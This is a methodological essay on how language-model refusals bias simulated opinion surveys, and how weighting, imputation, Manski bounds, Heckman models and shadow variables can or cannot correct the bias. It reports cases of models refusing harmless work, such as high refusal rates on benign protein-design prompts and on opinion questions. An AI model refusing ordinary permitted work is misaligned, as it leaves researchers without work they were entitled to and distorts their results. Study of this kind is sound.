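Suppose 1,000 personas answer questions about immigrants and welfare claimants. Half are hostile to immigrants, half are hostile to claimants, and the two attitudes are unrelated, so 250 personas are hostile to both groups. If the model abandons the questionnaire whenever both answers would be hostile, 750 personas remain. None of the remaining personas who are hostile to immigrants are also hostile to claimants, compared with half of the others. The correlation among the remaining personas is −0.5 instead of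 0, and a researcher might conclude that people who resent one group tend not to resent the other.

Refusals can also change how varied opinion appears without moving the average. Suppose 200 personas would give each answer on a five-point scale, and the model refuses half of the 1s and half of the 5s because both are extreme. The average stays at 3, but the standard deviation drops from 1.41 to 1.22, so the simulated public looks more moderate than it would have without refusals. Refusals can also increase the spread. If 70% of personas are hostile and the model refuses half of them and 5% of the others, the recorded hostile share is 55%, which makes opinion look more evenly divided than it is. The National Research Council says it is unclear whether nonresponse generally makes variability look too small or too large.

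### Trends across model versions

A survey repeated with a newer model can show a change caused only by different refusal rates. The invented survey, run with the old model, gave an estimate of 18.4%. Without refusals, the new model would also give 300 hostile answers from the 1,000 personas, but it refuses only 10% of those and 5% of the rest. The new survey therefore records 270 hostile answers out of 935, or 28.9%. Hostility seems to have risen by more than ten points between versions, although only the refusal rates changed.

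Refusal rates can change much more than this between versions. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) put 1,506 opinion questions to two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The March version answered 97.6% of them and the June version 22.1%. The June average would cover less than a quarter of the questions, so comparing it with the March average would mostly compare different sets of questions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave successive Claude models the same harmless protein-design prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Protein design is far from opinion research, but the result shows that large jumps between neighbouring versions still happen.

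A model's opinions can change while its response rate stays steady. GPT-3.5 answered almost all of the 1,506 questions in both March and June 2023, yet 27% of its answers changed. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the shift was a real change in the model's opinions rather than randomness.

Scoring refusals as answers creates a different kind of false trend. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared how harmful the responses of older and newer releases were, and counted refusals in the least harmful category. The newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often. Suppose a model's actual answers average 2 on a harm scale where a refusal scores 1. If the refusal rate falls from 50% to 10%, the overall average rises from 1.5 to 1.9, even though the answers are no more harmful. The researchers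 therefore say that harm scores should be read alongside refusal rates.

Pollsters face the same problem with people. Gelman, Goel and colleagues studied the 2012 US presidential campaign in *The Mythical Swing Voter* and found that campaign events changed who answered the polls more than they changed how people intended to vote. According to the blog post *dont believe the bounce* (2016), less than 2% of respondents changed their preference in the final month, and changes in how many Democrats and Republicans responded accounted for two-thirds of the apparent swings.

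Nonresponse can also hide a trend. Other measures of American civic life declined, but survey estimates of volunteering did not. One analysis described by the National Research Council attributes this to volunteers being more willing to answer surveys. As response rates fell, volunteers probably made up a growing share of respondents, which would have masked any decline in volunteering.

*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that simulated surveys usually report only one version of each model. Most therefore could not detect such effects. A researcher who compares versions can at least check whether the refusals changed for the same questions and personas. If they did, the difference in averages mixes any change in opinion with a change in which personas answered.

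### Refusals in a minimal-group experiment

The minimal-group experiment in social psychology tests whether people favour their own group even when the basis for grouping is trivial. In one version, experimenters sort people by whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then ask them to divide points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. People tend to give more to the member of their own group.

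Bose ran this experiment on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as part of PsyAgentBench. The design varied three features of the prompt:

- The groups were either the familiar Klee and Kandinsky groups or groups with nonsense names, to which an explicit coin flip had assigned the members.
- The prompt either named the experiment or presented the task as a routine allocation exercise.
- The model had no persona, an agreeable one ("warm, cooperative", and keen on group harmony), or a disagreeable one ("skeptical, independent-minded" and comfortable disagreeing).

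Each of the 12 combinations, or cells, had 160 trials, for 1,920 in total. The outcome was a favouritism index, calculated as the points given to the model's own group minus those given to the other group, divided by all the points available. An even split scores 0, and giving everything to one's own group scores 1. Bose uses about 0.35 as the figure for people.

The model often declined to allocate any points. The table shows the percentage of trials refused.

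| Groups | Experiment named? | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | No | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Klee and Kandinsky | Yes | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Coin flip | No | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Coin flip | Yes | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The refusal rate over all 12 cells is only 7.4%, but one cell lost almost a quarter of its trials and another lost none. In all four rows, the model refused most often without a persona. Bose reports that it refused 5 to 12 times as often without a persona as with one, but the ratio was less than 3 when groups were assigned by coin flip and the experiment was named.

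Naming the experiment raised refusals for the Klee and Kandinsky groups and lowered them for the coin-flip groups. Bose suggests that with obviously fictional groups, the name made clear that the task was a harmless exercise and not real discrimination. This explanation is plausible but untested. The 160 trials in a cell were also repeats of a small set of items, so they are weaker evidence than 160 independent trials.

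Bose calculated the favouritism index from the remaining trials. When the prompt named the experiment, the index with no persona or the agreeable persona was 0.215 to 0.248 for the Klee and Kandinsky groups and 0.134 to 0.146 for the coin-flip groups. With the disagreeable persona, it was 0.080 to 0.083. Bose warns that each figure comes from a differently filtered sample, and that we can't tell from the remaining trials whether the filtering raised or lowered it.

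The bias formula shows which of these comparisons are fragile. For the named Klee and Kandinsky groups, the index differs by 0.033 between no persona and the agreeable persona. The model refused 23.8% of the trials without a persona, so if those trials would have scored an average of 0.14 higher or lower than the recorded ones, refusals could create or erase the whole difference. Refusals are less likely to explain the disagreeable persona's lower score. To bring the no-persona index down to about 0.08, the refused trials would have had to average roughly −0.35 or lower, strongly favouring the other group. That is possible, but a model that refuses because it does not want to discriminate seems more likely to have split evenly between the groups.

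Bose nearly missed the refusals. The software searched for a list of phrases typed with straight apostrophes, but the model wrote curly ones, as in "can’t", so the software logged the refusals as unreadable outputs. Correcting the error probably changed none of the favouritism scores, since neither a refusal nor an unreadable output contains an allocation. But without the correction, readers would have mistaken the refusals for technical faults and had less reason to suspect that the scores came from selected samples.

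The experiment is good evidence that refusal rates can vary sharply between conditions of a single study, but its scope is narrow. A single author ran it on one model, through one provider and at one randomness setting. Both persona sentences describe a personality, so the experiment doesn't show whether a name alone or a demographic description would reduce refusals as much. Personas can also increase refusals in other models, as they did when Gemma 2 9B judged offensive language.

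Refusals may not be the main source of uncertainty in the favouritism scores. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models and found that a bare group label had a large effect only when the model lost nothing by giving points away. When the model could keep points for itself, the effect collapsed in every model that had shown it. Even a complete set of answers to Bose's version of the task would therefore be weak evidence of how the model treats its own group when it could keep the points instead.

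## Can weighting or imputation fill the gap?

Survey statisticians have well-established methods for handling missing answers, and free software makes them easy to use. The standard methods assume that answers are missing at random, given the persona and the question. If a model instead refuses because of the answer it would have given, the software still produces an estimate, but most of the bias can remain.

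### Dropping the gaps

The simplest approach is to leave the missing answers out. A researcher can drop every persona with a missing answer (complete-case analysis), or keep the persona and skip only the unanswered questions. Dropping whole personas discards a lot of data when the questionnaire is long. If a model has an independent 5% chance of refusing each of 20 questions, only 36% of personas will have a full set of answers.

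In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) had six models answer 100 questions from each of two US surveys, then measured how far each real respondent was from the most similar simulated one. They treated refusals and other unreadable answers as missing and skipped only those answers, comparing two respondents on the questions both had answered. In a test of different reasoning settings, at most 1.6% of answers were missing. Most of the missing answers came from five questions, and removing those questions barely changed the scores.

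Skipping unanswered questions can distort a comparison when one side has more gaps than the other. In the election survey, real people left 6.0% of answers blank and simulated respondents left almost none. Distances based on fewer questions vary more, so a person's nearest neighbour tends to look closer than it is. This made real people seem more alike and the models look worse by comparison. When Kumagae and Kaneko copied real people's gaps onto the simulated respondents, the models' scores on that survey improved by 0.03 to 0.05 from a starting range of 1.28 to 1.37. A score of 1 is as good as a second human sample. All six models still did worse than a baseline that drew each answer separately from the human totals.

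Dropping cases can be harmless in a regression, as Holtdirk and colleagues point out. Suppose a researcher predicts ideology from hostility to immigrants, and whether the model refuses depends only on that hostility. Too few hostile personas remain, but they have the same mix of ideologies as those that were dropped. The slope is still right if the true relationship is a straight line, though the estimated share of hostile personas is wrong.

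### Weighting the remaining answers

Weighting makes each recorded answer stand in for similar ones that are missing. The researcher sorts personas into groups by X, finds the share of each group that answered, P(R = 1 | X), and counts each recorded answer 1 / P(R = 1 | X) times. If half of a group answered, each of its answers counts twice. When X includes many characteristics, the groups become too small, so researchers usually estimate the probability with a regression model.

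In the invented survey of 1,000 personas, refusals lowered the hostile share from 30% to 18.4%. Suppose those personas belong to two groups of 500, one 50% hostile and the other 10% hostile. As before, the model refuses half of the hostile answers and 5% of the others. On average, the file then looks like this:

| Group | Hostile without refusals | Answers recorded | Hostile among recorded | Weight |
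|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 250 of 500 (50%) | 362.5 | 125 (34.5%) | 1.38 |
| Second | 50 of 500 (10%) | 452.5 | 25 (5.5%) | 1.10 |

After weighting, each group counts as 500 personas again, and the estimate is the average of 34.5% and 5.5%, or 20.0%. Weighting has recovered only 1.6 of the 11.6 missing percentage points.

Those 1.6 points came from correcting the mix of groups, since the first group had shrunk to 44% of the file. The other ten points were lost within the groups. In the first group, the 125 hostile answers and the 237.5 others all get a weight of 1.38, so the hostile share stays at 34.5%. To bring it back to 50%, the hostile answers would each need a weight of 2 and the others about 1.05. The researcher can't calculate those weights because the file doesn't show how many of the refusals were hostile answers.

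Researchers can't detect the problem from the response rates either. Suppose the model refused 27.5% of the first group and 9.5% of the second, regardless of their answers. Each group would have as many refusals as before, but weighting would now give the correct 30%.

More informative personas help, but they have to predict the opinion very well. Suppose the researcher could divide the same 1,000 personas into a group of 300 that is 90% hostile and a group of 700 that is about 4% hostile. Weighting would then give 26.4%, which is still 3.6 points too low. Age, party and religion rarely predict an opinion that well.

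### Multiple imputation

Imputation fills each blank with a plausible answer. The researcher fits a statistical model to the recorded answers, uses it to estimate how likely each answer is for a persona whose answer is missing, and draws one at random according to those probabilities. In multiple imputation, the researcher repeats this to make several completed datasets, analyses each one, and combines the results with Rubin's rules.

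Let m be the number of files, Q₁ to Qₘ the estimates from them, and U₁ to Uₘ the squared standard errors of those estimates. The combined estimate, Q̄, is the average of the Qs. Its variance is

T = Ū + (1 + 1/m) × B, where B = Σ(Qⱼ − Q̄)² / (m − 1).

Ū, the average of the Us, measures the ordinary sampling uncertainty. B is how much the estimates differ between files, which reflects the uncertainty about the missing answers.

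Suppose five completed files from the invented survey give hostile shares of 19.4%, 20.6%, 20.1%, 19.2% and 20.7%, for a combined estimate of 20.0%. In squared percentage points, Ū is about 1.6 and B is 0.47, so T is about 2.16 and the standard error is 1.47 points. The 95% interval, about 17% to 23%, is a little wider than the interval from a single completed file, as it should be, but it still excludes the correct 30%.

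Imputation gives the same 20% as weighting because it makes the same assumption. It fills about 34.5% of the first group's gaps with hostile answers, although 91% of those missing answers were hostile. Over both groups, it adds about 50 hostile answers instead of 150. Imputation can do better, but only if the model answered related questions. For example, a persona who was hostile to asylum seekers would probably have been hostile to immigrants too.

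Statisticians can also combine weighting with a model of the answers, so that the estimate is sound if either the weights or the model is right. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, tested this on simulated consumer surveys with missing human answers, using language-model predictions as extra information. When answers were missing at random and either the weights or the model was correct, the bias stayed below 0.03. When the gaps depended on the answers themselves, the bias was about 0.233, and intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so at most 0.2% of the time. Combining the two methods did not help because both assume that answers are missing at random.

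### Questions and personas with no answers

Weighting also requires every kind of persona to have some chance of answering, a condition statisticians call positivity. If a model always refuses a persona, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the dishonest tax accountant, P(R = 1 | X) is zero and the weight, 1/P(R = 1 | X), is undefined. There are also no answers from that persona for imputation to copy.

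Very low response rates cause a similar problem. If a model answers for only 2 of 100 personas in a group, each answer has a weight of 50, and the group's estimated hostile share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Tigre and Souto therefore set a minimum for the response probabilities. In a second test, they hid answers from real survey data and withheld 99 of 12,000 estimates under this rule.

A regression model can hide an empty group by producing an estimate for it anyway. If no young Muslim personas answered, for example, it can combine the patterns it found for young personas and for Muslim personas. Merging the group with a similar one also produces an estimate. Both methods assume that the personas the model refused to play would have answered like others it did play. When a model never answers a question, as happened with several European Social Survey items, there are no answers from other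 personas to use.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) compared dropping unusable outputs with filling them in, using a test of models' cultural values. Twenty models chose between two defensible actions in each of 225 short scenarios, 30 or 50 times per scenario. A model's score was the share of its choices that favoured, for example, secular over sacred values. Of the 148,500 English outputs, 2,658 (1.8%) were unusable. Only 51 of those were explicit refusals, and most of the rest were blank or unreadable.

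The main analysis dropped the unusable outputs, and an alternative replaced each one with the model's most common answer to the same scenario. Combining this choice with others, such as whether to drop scenarios with few valid runs, gave 48 specifications. The outcome was Kendall's W, which measures from 0 to 1 how consistent the ranking of the models stays when the topic, role, language or randomness setting changes. Replacing the unusable outputs instead of dropping them changed W by at most 0.0051, and the conclusions held in all 48 specifications.

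This is good evidence that the choice between these two methods did not affect the rankings, but it does little to show whether either method recovers missing answers. The typical model gave the same answer in about 99.5% of its runs, so filling a gap with the most common answer changed almost nothing. Neither method could help in the 38 cases where a model gave no usable answer to a scenario in any of its 30 runs, which left no common answer to copy. Those cases account for 1,140, or 43%, of the unusable outputs. Three models from the Russian company Yandex each lost 11 of the 225 scenarios this way, which could move a model's overall score by up to five percentage points.

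### Are refusals completely random?

Dropping refusals would be safe if they were missing completely at random. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) assume this in one of their simulations of incomplete benchmark results in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*. They list safety refusals alongside slow connections and exceeded rate limits, and argue that such failures are external to the test. But they also try to mimic questions that trigger safety mechanisms in their missing-not-at-random simulation, which hides the wrong answers to some questions.

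The second treatment is more realistic, because a safety refusal depends on the content of the request, whereas a rate limit depends on how many requests the researcher has sent. The assumption is easy to test, because it implies that refusal rates are the same for every question and persona, apart from chance. The rates often differ widely, as they did between conditions in Bose's minimal-group experiment and between personas in the abortion-stigma survey. But equal rates wouldn't prove the assumption, since a model could refuse the hostile answers in every group equally often.

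Qu and colleagues' method still recovered the ranking of the models well when wrong answers were missing. Rankings may therefore stay accurate even when missing answers would badly distort an average. But the simulation hid wrong answers to the same chosen questions for every model, whereas real models differ in which questions they refuse.

### Repairs tested on deleted human answers

Researchers can test a repair directly by deleting answers they already have and trying to restore them. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, did this with a survey of Florida residents about their preparations for Hurricane Milton. They kept 757 people's answers as a source of information and deleted answers from another 189 under four rules:

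- The first rule deleted 20% of the answers at random.
- The second deleted more answers from low-income and minority respondents.
- The third deleted more hurricane answers from people with low preparation scores, so the gaps depended on the answers.
- The fourth removed the whole hurricane section for anyone with at least two of four recorded vulnerabilities: low income, minority race, renting and disability.

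The table shows the average error in the restored hurricane answers, on a five-point scale. A positive number means the restored answers were too high. MICE and missForest are common imputation programs, and the language model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Repair | Random | Income and race | The answer | Whole section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting plus multiple imputation | +0.28 | −0.18 | +0.51 | −0.10 |
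| MICE | +0.07 | +0.01 | +0.33 | +0.15 |
| missForest | −0.04 | −0.14 | +0.22 | −0.63 |
| Claude, no examples | +0.53 | +0.43 | +0.87 | +0.61 |
| Claude, five random respondents as examples | +0.16 | 0.00 | +0.54 | +0.10 |
| Claude, similar respondents and survey patterns | +0.03 | −0.08 | +0.39 | −0.12 |

When deletion depended on the answer, the people whose answers disappeared had low scores, and every repair gave them scores that were too high. This includes the repairs made with two other Claude versions not shown here. If a silicon sample had lost its hostile answers, the same error would make the restored answers too mild.

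Wang and colleagues call the fourth rule missing not at random, but as they describe it, the rule uses only recorded characteristics, so the answers are missing at random given those characteristics. Imputation is difficult under this rule because there is a lack of similar people to copy from. missForest had the smallest typical error (root-mean-square error) under the other three rules, but under the fourth its answers were 0.63 points too low on average. The best Claude version had a slightly smaller typical error than missForest, 1.44 against 1.50. But its prompts included real answers from similar people among the 757, and information on how vulnerable people's answers differed from the average. If a model never plays a certain persona, a researcher has no such records from that model. The comparison is also uncertain because it involved only 72 vulnerable people and no significance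 tests.

An average error near zero can hide large errors in subgroups. Under the second rule, Claude with five random examples had an average error of 0.00, but only because it overestimated the answers of less vulnerable people by 0.34 points and underestimated those of vulnerable people by 0.41, and the two errors cancelled out. A comparison of the two groups using the restored data would have been wrong by about three-quarters of a point.

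Holtdirk and colleagues ran a larger test on 140 opinion questions from 14 Pew surveys. For each question, they took 500 respondents and deleted half of the answers, either at random, based on political ideology, or based on the answer itself. They then filled the gaps and estimated how strongly the opinion was related to ideology. The test was hard because they had chosen questions on which deleting by answer did the most damage.

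The next table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the correct value. MICE here predicts the missing answer and then copies a real answer from a respondent whose predicted answer was similar. The language model, gpt-oss-120b, stated a probability for each option, and the researchers drew answers from those probabilities.

| Method | Random | Ideology | The answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the gaps | 95.7% | 91.4% | 88.6% |
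| MICE | 95.7% | 95.4% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 similar respondents as examples | 90.6% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 76.3% | 65.1% | 77.8% |

With 100 examples, the language model's typical error was about the same as that of MICE, but its intervals contained the correct value less often. When Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller model on two questions, the intervals were wide enough for the random variation, so they attribute such misses to biased estimates. The language model also took about 15 minutes per run on specialised chips, while the statistical methods took a few seconds on an ordinary machine. Without examples, which is how silicon samples usually work, its intervals missed the correct value far more often than those from dropping records with gaps. Dropping did about as well as MICE when deletion depended on the answer, probably because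 the test used a regression slope. It would have done worse if the test had used an average.

The methods that predicted individual answers best were often not the best at imputation. Suppose 70% of a group supports a policy. Filling every gap with "support" gets 70% of the answers right but leaves no opponents among the filled answers. Drawing answers at random in a 70 to 30 ratio gets only 58% right but preserves the split. In Holtdirk and colleagues' test, a version of MICE based on decision trees had the best prediction score when deletion was random or depended on ideology, but its intervals contained the correct value only 80% and 85% of the time, respectively.

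Comparing whole distributions of answers did not solve this. Across ten methods, the correlation between the ranking by total variation distance and the ranking by error in the final estimate was 0.90 when deletion depended on ideology, but 0.08 when it depended on the answer. The methods that learned from the remaining answers reproduced the skew in those answers. The language model given no examples matched the true distribution best, but its intervals were among the least reliable.

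### Borrowing another model's answers

A researcher might send each refused prompt to a second model that rarely refuses and fill the blanks with its answers. This would fill even the empty groups, but it assumes that the second model answers as the first would have. In the invented survey, the first model refused 185 personas. The estimate would be about 22% if the second model gave hostile answers for 40% of them, and about 32% if it did so for 90%. The researcher could not tell from the first model's file which estimate is closer to the truth.

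Comparing the two models on prompts that both answered would reveal little about the hostile answers the first model refused to give, because most of its recorded answers are mild. Holtdirk and colleagues' results also suggest that good agreement on individual answers would not guarantee a good estimate.

Giving the second model some of the first model's answers as examples might make it answer more like the first. In both studies, the language models' imputations were more accurate when they were given examples from the same survey. But if the first model withheld its hostile answers, the examples would be too mild and could bias the second model in the same way. The alternative, imputing without examples, did worst in Holtdirk and colleagues' test.

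Both studies compared the filled answers with those of real people, so they are most relevant to the population quantity. Neither tested how well one model predicts another model's answers. Still, imputation with gpt-oss-120b and 100 examples was least reliable on surveys about race and about gender and leadership, subjects on which a model might also refuse to answer. Holtdirk and colleagues describe a language model's outside knowledge as "equally unverifiable" as the missing-at-random assumption. They suggest using that knowledge to explore alternative assumptions about the missing answers, not to produce the main estimate. For the invented survey, that would mean filling the blanks with several models in turn and reporting both the 22% and the 32%.

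## What can be said when refusal depends on the missing answer?

Reporting a range is sensible when answers are missing not at random, because the recorded data can't show which single estimate is right. The width of the range depends on what the researcher assumes about the refusals. All ranges below for the invented survey describe the model quantity, not the population quantity.

### Worst-case bounds

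The widest range assumes nothing about why the model refused. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derives it by splitting the average into a recorded part and a missing part:

E[Y] = P(R = 1) × E[Y | R = 1] + P(R = 0) × E[Y | R = 0].

The file supplies every term on the right-hand side except the last, the average of the missing answers. For a yes-or-no measure, that average must lie between 0 and 1, so substituting 0 and then 1 gives the bounds.

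In the invented survey of 1,000 personas, the file has 150 hostile answers and 185 refusals. The hostile share is 15% if no refusal replaced a hostile answer and 33.5% if every refusal did. These bounds include the correct 30%, which the ordinary 95% interval of 16% to 21% excluded. The width of the bounds is the refusal rate, so running more personas doesn't narrow them. Unlike weighting, the bounds also work for a persona that the model always refuses, though that persona's own range is 0% to 100%.

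Manski's example is a study of people who were homeless in Minneapolis in December 1985. Six months later, the interviewers could find only 64 of the 106 men in the sample, and 21 of those had a home. Dropping the other 42 men gives an estimate that 33% had a home, but men who had found one may have been easier or harder to trace. The worst-case bounds are 20%, if none of the missing men had a home, and 59%, if all of them did.

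Survey researchers have long found such ranges too wide. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 and gave them up as too conservative. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of nonresponse in the 1980 General Social Survey, gives a range of 37.5% to 62.5% for a survey with 25% nonresponse. It calls this range too wide for most purposes and the largest possible bias a poor guide to the probable bias. Both complaints are fair at high refusal rates. But if a model refuses 1% or 2% of the time, as many current models do on ordinary questions, the bounds are a percentage point or two apart and may be all a researcher needs.

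Comparing two groups is harder because the range for their difference is as wide as their two separate ranges combined. In the second invented set of 1,000 personas, from another religion, the model refused 5% regardless of content, so the bounds are 28.5% and 33.5%. The first religion could be anywhere from 18.5 points less hostile than the second to 5 points more hostile, so the recorded gap of 11.6 points does not show that the two differ.

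In Bose's minimal-group experiment, the bounds settle one comparison but not another. Bose does not calculate them, but we can from the published refusal rates. The favouritism index runs from −1 to 1, so the gap between the bounds is twice the refusal rate. The table covers the Klee and Kandinsky groups when the prompt named the experiment. For the first two rows, Bose gives the index only as a range, 0.215 to 0.248, which the table rounds down to 0.2.

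| Persona | Refused | Recorded index | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | about 0.2 | −0.09 to 0.39 |
| Agreeable | 2.5% | about 0.2 | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| Disagreeable | 1.9% | about 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

Without a persona, the model might strongly favour its own group or slightly favour the other. The agreeable and disagreeable ranges don't overlap, so refusals can't explain the difference between those two personas, whatever the model would have done in the refused trials. Sampling error and unreadable outputs would widen all three ranges somewhat.

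Researchers can safely narrow the bounds if they know that some gaps have nothing to do with the answers. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for a study of HIV in Malawi, where some results were missing because of careless data collection and others because people had moved away. It treats both kinds of gap as unrelated to HIV status and applies worst-case bounds only to the rest. The assumption is debatable for people who moved, since their health may differ from that of people who stayed. In a simulated survey, gaps caused by server outages are more clearly unrelated to the answers. If an outage had caused 85 of the 185 gaps, the researcher could drop those personas and narrow the range from 15%–33.5% to 16.4%–27.3%.

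### Assumptions about the refused answers

Let p be the share of refusals that hide a hostile answer. In the invented survey,

total hostile share = 0.15 + 0.185p.

This is a simple pattern-mixture model, which describes the recorded and missing answers separately and then combines them in proportion to their numbers. Roderick Little developed such models in *Pattern-mixture models for multivariate incomplete data* (1993) and *A Class of Pattern-Mixture Models for Normal Incomplete Data* (1994). The second paper considers a variable X that is always recorded and a variable Y that is sometimes missing, and lets the probability that Y is missing depend on a combination such as X + kY. If k is 0, the answers are missing at random. If k is very large, the probability depends almost entirely on Y. The researcher has to choose k because it can't be estimated from the data.

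In a sensitivity analysis, the researcher tries a series of values and reports how the result changes. The next table does this for p. Its last two columns show how often the model must have refused each kind of answer for that value of p to be right.

| p | Total hostile share | Hostile answers refused | Other answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0% | 0% | 21.8% |
| 18.4% | 18.4% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
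| 54% | 25.0% | 40% | 11.3% |
| 81% | 30.0% | 50% | 5% |
| 100% | 33.5% | 55.2% | 0% |

For at least a quarter of the personas to be hostile, p must therefore be at least 54%, which means the model refused hostile answers at least about 3.5 times as often as others. Readers can judge that ratio more easily than p. The table also shows that some conclusions need no assumption about p, since no value of p makes a majority of the personas hostile.

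A researcher needs evidence from outside the recorded answers to defend a range for p. Rubin (1975), in *A Method for Formalizing Subjective Notions About the Effect on Non-Respondents*, proposed a Bayesian method that turns a judgement about the people who didn't respond into an interval for what the average would have been if everyone had responded. The method relies heavily on background facts recorded for both respondents and nonrespondents. Someone running a simulated survey can also experiment on the model, for example by writing the attitude into the prompt, as Lyman and colleagues did, and comparing how often the model refuses hostile and mild personas. If it refused 40% of the hostile ones and 10% of the mild ones, a ratio of around four would be a reasonable starting point for the main survey, though the ratio might be somewhat different for personas that don't state the attitude.

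Researchers should fix the range of refusal ratios they will consider before they see which values support their conclusion. The range should also be wide, as the invented survey shows. Assuming only that the model refuses hostile answers at least as often as others, which is plausible for most models, raises the lower bound from 15% to 18.4%. If the researcher also assumes that the model refuses hostile answers at most five times as often, the bounds become 18.4% and 27.0%. This result looks much more useful, but it excludes the correct 30% because the true ratio is ten.

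Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) makes the same point about the missing-at-random assumption, which yields a single number but may make the inference much less credible. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends starting from the data alone, adding assumptions in steps, and reporting how each one changes the range. For the invented survey, such a report would list 15%–33.5%, then 18.4%–33.5%, then 18.4%–27.0%, and readers could use the narrowest range whose assumptions they accept.

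### Heckman's selection model

Economists often try to estimate how refusal depends on the answer instead of assuming it. The best-known method comes from *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979), which applied it to women's labour supply. Economists see a wage only for women who work, and women who would earn little may be less likely to work.

For a simulated survey, let Y be a hostility score and let S be the model's readiness to answer, which nobody observes. The two equations are

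Y = a + bX + u

S = c + dX + eW + v, where R = 1 if S > 0.

X is a characteristic of the persona, W is some other variable that affects refusal, and u and v stand for everything else. Heckman's method assumes that u and v follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If the model tends to refuse when the answer would be hostile, ρ is negative. The average of the recorded answers is then

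E[Y | X, W, R = 1] = a + bX + ρσλ,

where σ is the standard deviation of u. The last factor, λ, is the inverse Mills ratio, which is large for personas the model usually refuses and close to zero for those it almost always plays. The researcher first estimates λ for each persona from the pattern of refusals, then includes it in a regression of the recorded answers on X. The coefficient on λ is an estimate of ρσ, and a + bX is the average with the effect of refusals removed. If ρ is zero, the extra term disappears, and an ordinary regression on the recorded answers is unbiased, as *The Heckman Sample Selection Model*, a set of course notes, explains.

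The method needs W, a variable that changes refusal but not the answer. In the weighting example, the model answered 72.5% of the time in the first group and 90.5% in the second, so λ is 0.46 and 0.19 respectively. Without W, the researcher has only two recorded averages to estimate the three unknowns a, b and ρσ. The averages might differ because the groups differ or because refusals distorted them, and the researcher can't separate the two effects with these data.

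With more detailed personas, the calculation will produce an answer even without W, because λ is a curve and bX is a straight line. But that answer depends entirely on assuming a straight line and a normal distribution. Manski reviews studies in which small departures from those assumptions caused large errors, and concludes that the method "trades one set of assumptions for another". He suggests comparing its results with the worst-case bounds. Any estimate outside the bounds must be wrong, but an estimate may still be wrong if it falls inside them.

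### Can randomised wording serve as an instrument?

A variable that changes refusal without changing the answer is an instrument for refusal. In wage studies, economists have used variables such as having young children, which may affect whether a woman works but not the wage an employer would offer her. Critics can always argue that such a variable does affect wages. A researcher running a simulated survey seems better placed, because they can create an instrument by randomly giving half of the personas a wording that the model refuses less often.

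An instrument can narrow the bounds even without Heckman's normal distribution. Suppose a second random set of 1,000 personas is asked with a new wording and gives 270 hostile answers and 170 refusals. The worst-case bounds for this set are 27% and 44%. If the wording doesn't affect the answers, the hostile share is the same in both sets, so it must also lie within the first set's bounds of 15% and 33.5%. That leaves a range of 27% to 33.5%. Manski shows that this assumption, unlike missing at random, can be refuted. If the two sets' ranges do not overlap, the wording must have changed the answers.

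Random assignment makes the wording unrelated to the persona, but the wording can still influence what the model says. In Bose's experiment, the disagreeable persona sentence removed most of the refusals, as an instrument should, but the favouritism index fell as well. If none of the persona sentences had affected the allocations, the three ranges in the table above would share at least one value. The agreeable and disagreeable ranges do not overlap, so at least one of those two sentences changed how the model divided the points.

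The agreeable sentence looks like a better instrument, since it also removed most of the refusals while leaving the recorded index about the same. But the index's possible range without a persona is so wide that we would miss even a large effect of the sentence on the index. Telling the model that it "values group harmony highly" could easily affect how it treats two groups.

More neutral changes in wording can also alter the answers. In Röttger and colleagues' test, swapping "thoughts" for "view" reversed one of GPT-3.5's answers. A line saying that the survey is for academic research might reduce refusals, but it might also make the model answer more like a textbook.

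Randomly switching a provider's filter on and off would be a much more credible instrument if the filter checks only finished answers, because the switch could not affect what the model wrote. But a researcher who can switch the filter off can read the answers it would have blocked, and so doesn't need an instrument.

### Shadow variables

A shadow variable is related to the answer but unrelated to refusal once the answer is known. In symbols, a shadow variable F satisfies

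P(F | Y, X, R = 1) = P(F | Y, X, R = 0).

For example, suppose each persona in the invented survey also says whether they would mind having an immigrant as a neighbour, a milder question that the model never refuses. Among the recorded answers, 80% of hostile personas and 20% of the others would mind. Among the 185 refusals, 127 personas (68.6%) would mind. If F is a valid shadow variable, the 80% and 20% rates also apply to the refusals, so

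0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.686.

This gives p = 81% and an estimated hostile share of 30%, which is correct. The refusals depended on the missing answers, but the researcher did not have to assume anything about how strong that dependence was.

The method works well here because F is strongly related to the answer. If the rates had been 52% and 48%, a two-point error in the figure corresponding to 68.6% would have moved p by 50 points. F also needs enough different values. Classical shadow-variable methods require completeness, which means roughly that F must distinguish every possible answer from the others. A yes-or-no F generally can't do this for a five-point scale.

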